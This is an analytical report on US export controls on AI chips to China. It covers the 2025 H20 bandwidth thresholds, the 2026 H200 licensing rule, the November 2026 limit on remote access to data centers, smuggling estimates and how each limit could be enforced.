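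Companies could evade a minimum efficiency rule like China's by reversing the buyer's trick in the table. NVIDIA could ship a chip with a low power setting that passes, and the customer could turn the power up after delivery. But the Chinese authorities can send inspectors to read the meters, while BIS has to rely mostly on what a chip can do when it leaves the seller. Performance per watt is therefore a poor measure for a government that controls only the sale, though it is workable for one that controls the data center.

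## Limits on memory speed: the H20 license of 2025 and the H200 rule of 2026

Memory bandwidth is easier to regulate at the point of sale than performance per watt, because makers print it on data sheets and buyers cannot change it much afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left memory bandwidth out of the AI chip limits of 2022 and 2023, so NVIDIA could sell the H20. The United States closed that gap in two steps, in December 2024 and April 2025. In January 2026 it opened a way to sell much faster chips, under a higher memory limit.

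### From the memory stack to the whole chip

The December 2024 limit applied to the memory itself. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a license for export to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its area. NVIDIA's H200, an H100 with newer memory, has six stacks that together supply 4,800 gigabytes per second, or 800 each. If a stack covers about 120 square millimeters, it supplies 6.7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A graphics memory chip on the RTX 5090 supplies 112 gigabytes per second from a package of about 170 square millimeters, or 0.7 per square millimeter. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

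BIS's restrictions on HBM hurt Huawei, which needs separate HBM stacks to build its own chips. They did not affect the H20, because BIS exempted HBM that a maker had already packaged with a processor.

On April 9, 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS sent this requirement to companies by letter and did not publish the thresholds. That month, the *Financial Times* reported on a message in which Intel gave the figures to its Chinese customers. Intel said a chip needs a license if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, the bandwidth of its other connections reaches 1,100, or the two add up to 1,700.

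The table compares four chips with these figures. It counts both directions of each link, as BIS does elsewhere.

| | Memory (gigabytes per second) | Other connections | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| License needed from | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,344 | 128 | 1,472 |

The speed of the H20's links alone would not have put it over the limit. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used graphics memory instead of HBM, and Reuters reported a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, 0.1 percent below the threshold. The threshold is also consistent with a change to NVIDIA's gaming cards that year, when the company replaced the 5090 D with a version that had a quarter less memory bandwidth.

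The new limit increased the power a buyer needs for decoding. Three 5090 D V2 cards have about the memory bandwidth of one H20, but they are rated at a combined 1,725 watts, compared with 400 for the H20. The cards would not draw all of that while waiting for memory, but the difference is still large. The 2023 limits had pushed NVIDIA toward a chip that wasted electricity when processing prompts but saved it when generating answers, and the 2025 limit removed that saving.

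### What became of the H20

NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the license requirement began, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Wccftech reported that NVIDIA applied in July 2025 to resume sales, saying US officials had assured it of licenses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected that the H20 had helped companies like DeepSeek rise.

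Washington granted licenses for the H20 in August, and President Trump announced that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Meanwhile, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had also told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which was below the threshold, so neither chip had much of a market.

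### Two ceilings for the H200

In December 2025, Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The table also includes a Blackwell chip from the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's 72-chip rack.

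| | Ceiling | H200 | MI325X | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 21,000 | 15,832 | 20,800 | 40,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Maximum power (watts) | none | 700 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The H200 is about a quarter below both ceilings. AMD's MI325X is within 1 percent of the first and 8 percent of the second, so BIS may have based the ceilings on that chip.

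NVIDIA could also meet the rule's numerical limits by halving a Blackwell chip, which consists of two dies. A chip with one die would have a TPP of about 20,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. BIS blocked this with conditions unrelated to speed. According to its summary, the policy applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

### Half of American shipments

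The amended regulation does not repeat that restriction. Instead, it caps exports of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. In the introduction to the rule, BIS applies the percentage to the amount of product shipped, while the regulation applies it to aggregate TPP. Both give the same limit for a single model, since every unit has the same TPP.

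The cap changes the incentive behind the A800, H800 and H20. A chip's export allowance is half the number sold to American customers, so a chip made only for China has none. To export a half-size Blackwell, a maker would first have to sell many of them to Americans, who can buy the full chip instead. The cap also limits how long a maker can keep exporting an old chip, because the chip's allowance stops growing once American customers move to newer ones.

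Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. This addresses the complaint that each H20 took up capacity American buyers could have used. The condition mentions foundries, the factories that make logic chips, but not HBM, which is also scarce.

BIS also set conditions for the buyers. They may not be military users, and they have to screen their customers and secure the building. Cloud providers must keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. Cloud providers and their customers may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the license does not already name, unless BIS authorizes it. Read literally, that would prevent them from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Alibaba and DeepSeek regularly do.

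### A laboratory that need not measure power

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no stake in any party to the deal must test it. The laboratory can test a sample that it picks from the batch. It must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are no higher than the application states.

This is a change from the earlier rules, under which BIS relied on advertised figures. But no program keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time, so a speed test can show that a chip is faster than its maker declared, but a low result doesn't prove that the declared figure is right. To confirm that figure, the laboratory would also have to check the number of active units and the highest clock rate.

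Applicants must report a fifth specification, the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets no limit on it and does not list it among the specifications the laboratory must confirm. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, although the MI325X draws up to 300 watts more. BIS can use the figure to work out how much electricity a buyer's cluster would need and ask whether the building described in the application can supply it.

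The testing requirement also determines the chips' route. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must be shipped there first. The US government can then collect a 25 percent import tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The same hall with H200s

Data centers can adopt the H200 easily. It matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, power rating (700 watts) and NVLink speed (900 gigabytes per second), and it fits the same kind of eight-chip server, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. An operator can replace a hall of H800s with H200s without changing the power supply or cooling, and would get 43 percent more memory bandwidth, 76 percent more memory and more than twice the NVLink speed.

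The table compares the two export chips with the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72 in the same 1-megawatt hall as before.

| | H20 | H200 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 656 | 504 | 360 |
| Racks | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| Heat per full rack (kilowatts) | 39 | 41 | 130 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 97 | 499 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2,620 | 2,420 | 2,880 |
| Total memory (terabytes) | 63 | 71 | 67 |

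With H200s instead of H20s, the hall has five times the arithmetic speed but 8 percent less memory bandwidth. For a single user, the H200 is faster at both reading the prompt and generating the response. Running the 30-billion-weight model from earlier examples, it reads a 2,000-token prompt in 0.12 seconds instead of 0.81, then generates each token in 12.5 milliseconds instead of 15. One H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

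The Blackwell racks do 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the H200s on the same power supply, but have only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The operator would have to install liquid cooling to use them. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell chips in air-cooled servers of eight, but these draw about 14 kilowatts each, so a rack holds fewer of them.

Danfoss puts racks in Chinese AI data centers at 20 to 40 kilowatts, which is enough for one to three H200 servers, while an NVL72 would need several times that much power. The January rule therefore happens to permit about the fastest NVIDIA hardware that existing Chinese data centers can accept without rebuilding. It would also have reduced electricity use, since training a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about a fifth as much electricity on H200s as on H20s. BIS gave neither point as a reason for the rule.

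### How far behind the exported chip is

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT estimate that the change of policy reduced the gap between the best controlled NVIDIA chip and the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The B300, NVIDIA's best chip of 2025, has a TPP of about 56,000, which is 23.6 times the H20's 2,368 and 3.54 times the H200's 15,832. The H800, the best chip NVIDIA could sell under the 2022 limits, has the same TPP as the H200, so the gap under those limits is also 3.54 times.

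The 2026 policy is therefore as permissive on arithmetic speed as the one BIS abandoned in 2023 for being too weak. It is more permissive on the speed of links between chips, since the H200 keeps the NVLink speed that Nvidia reduced in the H800.

The estimate depends heavily on some of its assumptions. It compares every set of limits with the same 2025 chip, but when NVIDIA was selling the H800, its best American product was the H100, which had the same TPP. It also treats the H20 and H200 as exportable, although the H20 has needed a license since April 2025 and the H200 still needs one.

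The B300 reaches a TPP of 56,000 only with 4-bit numbers, which suit running models better than training them. At 16 bits, a current Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200 and 17 times as fast as an H20. The B300 has only 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth. If the comparison includes other makers and uses AMD's MI325X as the best exportable chip instead of the H200, the B300's lead in TPP falls to 2.7 times.

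If the ceilings stay where they are and TPP doubles every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, the gap will grow back to 23.6 in just under four years.

A ratio between single chips also doesn't measure how many chips China gets. BIS has approved roughly 879,000 AI chips for China. If all of them were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 248,000 B300s.

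### Many licenses and few deliveries

That total comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which covers applications for NVIDIA and AMD chips. The companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000. If the approved chips were all one model, the 50 percent cap would require American shipments of at least 1.76 million. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

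By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy H200s. But on July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The obstacle was the Chinese government, whose planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Each company's American license reportedly allowed up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of these chips kept off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong.

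AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November and that the city does not have the electricity to run them. The chips would fill 75,000 servers, which would draw 765 megawatts at full load, or about 1,070 megawatts with air cooling. Running and cooling them for a year would take 9.4 billion kilowatt-hours, around a fifth of what the whole city uses. The mainland could easily supply that much.

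AsiaOne also relays a report that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s into China in total. Officials told companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running models. This division makes sense technically because Chinese chips and their software are weakest at training.

Scarcity has driven up prices. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (around $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Electricity for such a server, including cooling, costs about $7,500 a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so buyers at these prices are unlikely to choose a chip for its energy efficiency.

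On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them to China. AsiaOne notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At $27,000 per chip, the price Reuters had reported in December 2025, that is about 89,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so NVIDIA cannot have booked most of it as sales that quarter.

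The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have instead ordered over 3 million units of a weaker card, the RTX Pro 5500, for more than $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) reports that the card has as many cores as the RTX 5090, has 84 gigabytes of graphics memory, and costs about $11,400. Neither article gives its memory bandwidth, but if the April 2025 threshold applies, the bandwidth must be below 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's. The card would then decode at about a third of the H20's speed, though it costs nearly as much.

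NVIDIA may be able to fill only 5 to 10 percent of these orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether to sell

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive for most of this period, argued that refusing to sell gives the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Developers there would then write software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei would use the revenue to catch up. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes Huang telling an interviewer in April that conceding the market is "a disservice to our country".

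In a statement reproduced in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), BIS defended the rule by stressing that applicants must protect American supply and submit the chips to testing. According to the rule, its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Moolenaar (2025) warned of "potentially millions of chips" generations ahead of what China could make. He asked the Commerce Department to explain the evidence behind the decision by January 15, the day the rule ultimately took effect. A week later, the House Foreign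 Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

The license data gave critics further grounds to object, because the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not by itself bar exports, but approving listed companies is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes military users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also alleges that NVIDIA asked to sell through companies that may be fronts for smugglers.

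Much of the dispute is about whether H200s sold to China would replace Huawei chips or add to them. For now, they would mostly add to them. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, limited by a shortage of memory rather than of customers. The approved licenses, if they were all for H200s, would have given China the same amount of additional computing power. Huawei would still have sold every chip it could make, so the H200 sales would have cost it little revenue. Huang's argument becomes stronger if Huawei's output grows enough for it to need those customers.

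Beijing seems to agree with Huang that buying American chips creates dependence, since it has rejected most of them. But its policy also supports the opposing argument from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, that easing the shortage gives China time to complete its move to domestic chips. If Beijing admits H200s only for training and uses only Chinese processors to answer users, it gets help where its own chips are weakest and still guarantees Huawei a market.

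## A limit on whole data centers: the rule of November 2026

A limit on individual chips does not stop a customer from using thousands of them at once. The United States has twice tried to limit their combined computing power as well, measured by aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The first attempt, in January 2025, would have given countries and companies allowances but never took effect. The second has applied since November 19, 2026, and limits how much computing power a data center may provide to Chinese companies without a license.

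### Allowances for whole countries

The first attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. It would have capped most other countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The law firm O'Melveny lists India, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel among the countries with caps.

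Some chips did not count against a country's allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that sales under ordinary licenses would count, but a data center company it had approved in advance would get its own allowance. Small orders fell under a license exception, which allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*.

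SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the caps would hurt planned sites in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East but might not reduce total chip shipments. Companies would build more in the United States and allied countries, and large American cloud companies would do a larger share of the building elsewhere. These predictions were never tested, because BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which was due to take effect two days later (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

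### Renting chips instead of buying them

Dropping the Diffusion Rule left Chinese companies with a simple way to use chips they could not buy. A subsidiary in another country could rent them from a local data center and use them over the internet. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. The bureau presumes that it will deny licenses for such sales, even for the H200.

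BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In early 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the chip limits.

Congress has worked since 2024 on giving BIS clear authority over rented computing. The Remote Access Security Act, which would do this, has passed the House twice but not the Senate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such broad authority over an international service.

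The administration acted first, releasing the new rule in mid-November. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (A recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use.) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the rule's timing with reports about Megaspeed, a Chinese company that made deals worth $12 billion for NVIDIA chips, some of which may have gone to China.

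### What needs a license now

Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere abroad, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, but only China has large AI companies. BIS judges applications case by case. The license requirement applies to the chips, and the rule still does not treat renting out computing power as an export.

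Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as one unit. Because the definition includes digital links, an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the machines out, though that might work under the 2022 supercomputer definition.

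The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H200s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator now needs a license because the chips' use has changed, even though they have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The condition also applies to chips put into a foreign-made server, although American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product are often exempt from export rules.

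Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large businesses of this kind abroad.

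A separate part of the rule requires a license for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. SemiAnalysis expected much the same shift toward American companies from the Diffusion Rule. Both the American and the Malaysian company still need a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

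### Twelve million TPP in a building

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to about 758 of them, or 214 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra (the B300), which has a TPP of about 56,000. The table also includes the older A100, whose server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. The table uses 10.2 kilowatts for an H200 server and 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 B300s. Site power includes a tenth for networks and storage, and a PUE of 1.4 for the air-cooled A100s and H200s and 1.2 for the liquid-cooled B300s.

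| At 12,000,000 TPP | A100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,404 | 758 | 214 |
| Racks | 51 | 24 | 3 |
| Server power (megawatts) | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Site power (megawatts) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 750 | 750 | 535 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4,900 | 3,640 | 1,710 |
| Total memory (terabytes) | 192 | 107 | 58 |

A customer at the limit gets more from the H200s than from the B300s in most respects, including 40 percent more 16-bit speed and more than twice the memory bandwidth for decoding. This is because the B300 reaches its TPP only with 4-bit numbers, so its 4-bit speed counts toward the limit even if the customer works at 16 bits. The B300s are better only for customers who use 4-bit numbers. They then provide about 3,000 petaflops, compared with 1,500 from the H200s at 8 bits, the H200's shortest fast format.

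The H200s also use 2.7 times as much electricity. An operator who serves Chinese customers right up to the limit therefore has a reason to keep older, less efficient chips for them and give the new ones to everyone else. Three full racks of B300s (216 chips) would exceed the limit by less than 1 percent, so the operator would have to hold back two chips.

The limit is low compared with the largest AI clusters, which have hundreds of thousands of chips, but it still allows a data center to train a large model. Training DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months on 758 H200s. It would take about seven months on 214 B300s running at the same share of their peak speed, but with roughly half the electricity.

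Data centers can also avoid the rule by using chips outside entry 3A090. According to Morrison Foerster, the new requirement covers chips in that entry and computers that contain them. On that reading, a foreign data center filled with H20s, which fall just outside the entry, would need no license under this rule at any size. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 758 H200s would take about 5,070 H20s and about 7.7 megawatts.

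### What operators have done so far

The effects reported in the first two weeks were mostly commercial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their NVIDIA chips, and banks had put loans for such projects on hold.

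Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for an H800, that would rent about 720,000 chips for a year. But some of the delayed projects may go ahead once operators have licenses. The license requirement for the five countries, which affects operators without Chinese customers, probably also caused part of the disruption.

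### What they may do next

One predicted change in how data centers operate is that operators will divide their Chinese business among separate sites, each below the limit. This would work well for running finished models. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on one H200 server, so an operator could run 94 independent copies at one site and more at the next, and the sites would not need to exchange data while the models answer questions. If the operator balanced requests between the sites, however, they might count as linked. To avoid this, it would have to give up some flexibility and keep spare machines at each site for busy hours.

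Splitting a training run across sites is much harder, because the chips need a network to exchange results, and that network would make the sites linked data centers under the rule. In this respect the definition fits BIS's aim, since it restricts large training runs more than it restricts many small copies of a model.

A customer might also do the splitting itself by renting 750 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would exceed the limit on its own. If the customer's software then spread one job across all ten, it is unclear whether the data centers would count as linked, or how any operator would know.

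Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the chips that serve everyone else. In an ordinary cloud, customers share a pool of chips, so one can use those that another leaves idle. If 758 H200s were reserved for Chinese customers, any they weren't using would sit idle unless the operator lent them to others, and idle servers still draw power. The operator would need more chips and somewhat more electricity to do the same total work.

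The rule's effect also depends on whether operators must add together the computing power that different customers rent. Suppose two Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s in the same building. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit, but each has only 7.9 million. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing power for "companies", which suggests adding them together, while BIS's introduction to the rule uses both "companies" and "an entity". The law firm lists the threshold and how to add up computing power as key issues for public comments, which BIS accepts until January 19, 2027.

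Keeping a data center just below the limit would follow the pattern that chipmakers set with the H20 and the RTX 4090 D. Because the limit applies to computing speed and not to total computing, a customer could run 750 H200s nonstop for a year without a license but would need one to run 7,500 for five weeks, which is about the same amount of work. The rule therefore favors long runs on small clusters over short runs on large ones. The delay would matter more to a company racing to release its next model than to a university.

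According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis predicts that Chinese companies will train their models in China and run them abroad. This is consistent with the difficulty of splitting a training run and with Beijing's instruction to keep H200s for training. But there are few H200s on the mainland, so much of the training would have to move to Huawei's chips. A training run on Huawei's CloudMatrix in China would use about 2.5 times as much electricity as the same run on rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

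Chinese companies could also train models in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that they may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. The new license requirement applies to exports, and these chips never leave the country. The American grid would then carry the extra load.

### Chips that reached China anyway

A limit on rented computing matters less if buyers can smuggle chips into China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up there, not counting chips like the H20 that NVIDIA designed to pass the limits. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model, which tracks the production and destination of AI chips.

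If the 1.5 gigawatts refers to server power, it would run about 1.2 million H100s or about 830,000 Blackwell chips. At 16-bit precision, those Blackwell chips would be as fast as about 2.1 million H100s. Either amount is larger than Huawei's expected output for 2026, although the smuggled chips arrived over a longer period. Either would also be more than 1,500 times what the new rule lets one data center of H200s provide without a license.

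Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, which is legal in itself.

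Servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server and far above that of an ordinary one. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion for the year, and they believe that even more chips reach China through the United States.

This is good evidence for large-scale smuggling but not for the exact figure of 1.5 gigawatts. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Some of the AI servers in it may be legal, although known deliveries of licensed H200s, worth around $0.5 billion, were too small to explain much of the total. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot easily check the rest of the calculation.

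### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS described the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company needs a license to own a chip in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the company rent the same chip nearby. BIS also listed the uses that concerned it, including weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. In 2023 it concentrated on training, but it now wants to restrict computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models.

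TPP is not well suited to the second of these aims. Unlike the H200 rule, the November limit does not include memory bandwidth, so customers with A100s can have almost three times the memory bandwidth of customers with B300s at the same aggregate TPP.

Operators' lawyers have objected mainly to how the rule treats earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of those deployments "significant but contestable". Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies had relied on BIS's opinion that such rentals were not exports. Now they have 90 days to get a license, and those who fail may lose access to future chips even though they broke no rule when they signed their contracts. BIS's position also has some merit, since operators have no right to buy more American chips, and exempting existing contracts would have left the largest rentals untouched.

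BIS's authority is also in some doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by an AI policy institute, supports the bill in Congress partly because present law does not clearly cover rented computing. BIS avoided part of that problem by regulating the chips. But when an operator only gives a different customer access to a machine, the connection to an export is weak. Supporters of these controls do not consider the matter settled, since IAPS also wants the Senate to widen the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure.

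NVIDIA called the Diffusion Rule misguided in January 2025. Jensen Huang argues that chip limits send customers to Huawei, and the counterargument is that Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to serve them. Both points also apply to rentals, so the rule would first reduce Chinese companies' total computing power and help Huawei later, if at all.

Patel, Doug and colleagues favor some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. The five-country requirement is most open to that criticism because it delays sales to every non-American operator in those countries, whoever its customers are. BIS also threatens import restrictions and further license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion, which goes well beyond deciding where a chip may go.

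### Counting chips or reading the meter

To enforce the limit, BIS or an operator has to find out how much computing power a data center provides to Chinese companies. Counting the chips is the easy part. An inspector could walk past 95 servers in 24 racks, compare the serial numbers with the sales records and multiply the number of chips by the TPP on the data sheet.

Finding out who uses the chips is harder. Software assigns them to customers and can change the assignment within minutes, so the inspector depends on the operator's logs. A customer can hide a Chinese parent company behind several other companies, which is why BIS requires data centers to investigate indirect ownership. The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to check. The same chip can recommend videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, so someone has to know what the customer is running.

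An electricity meter is harder to falsify than a log, and it runs all the time. Utilities also know, before any chips arrive, how much power a building can draw. But power is a poor measure of computing. A site with 1.5 megawatts could provide about 6 million TPP with A100s, 12 million with H200s or 32 million with B300s. A megawatt limit that held a B300 site to 12 million TPP would hold an A100 site to about 2.2 million. It would also give buyers a reason to get the newest chips, which are the ones BIS most wants to control.

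Server power is more useful for setting an upper bound on a site's computing performance. A site using B300s needs at least 0.4 megawatts of server power to reach the limit, so a site with less power cannot exceed it with those chips, whatever its owner has declared. The bound will need frequent revision as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency NVIDIA advertises for its Rubin generation, less than 0.1 megawatts would be enough to reach the limit.

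In a 100-megawatt data center, 758 H200s account for about 1.5 percent of the power, and no one could tell from the site's electricity meter whether a Chinese company was using them. In China, a constant load of 1.5 gigawatts would use about 13 billion kilowatt-hours a year, only about 0.13 percent of the country's electricity. The Chinese government controls access to the meters there and has no reason to help BIS. SemiAnalysis instead looks for smuggling by comparing the number of chips that leave the factories with the data centers known to exist outside China.

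A count of chips is a better basis for the November limit than power, but power can be used to check what operators declare. If an operator reports 700 H200s for its Chinese customers, the site should need at most about 1.4 megawatts for them, and a reading of 3 megawatts would call for an explanation. The check only works if those customers have their own hall and meter. Separating them, as Morrison Foerster suggests for legal reasons, would also make the limit easier to enforce, even though it leaves more chips idle.
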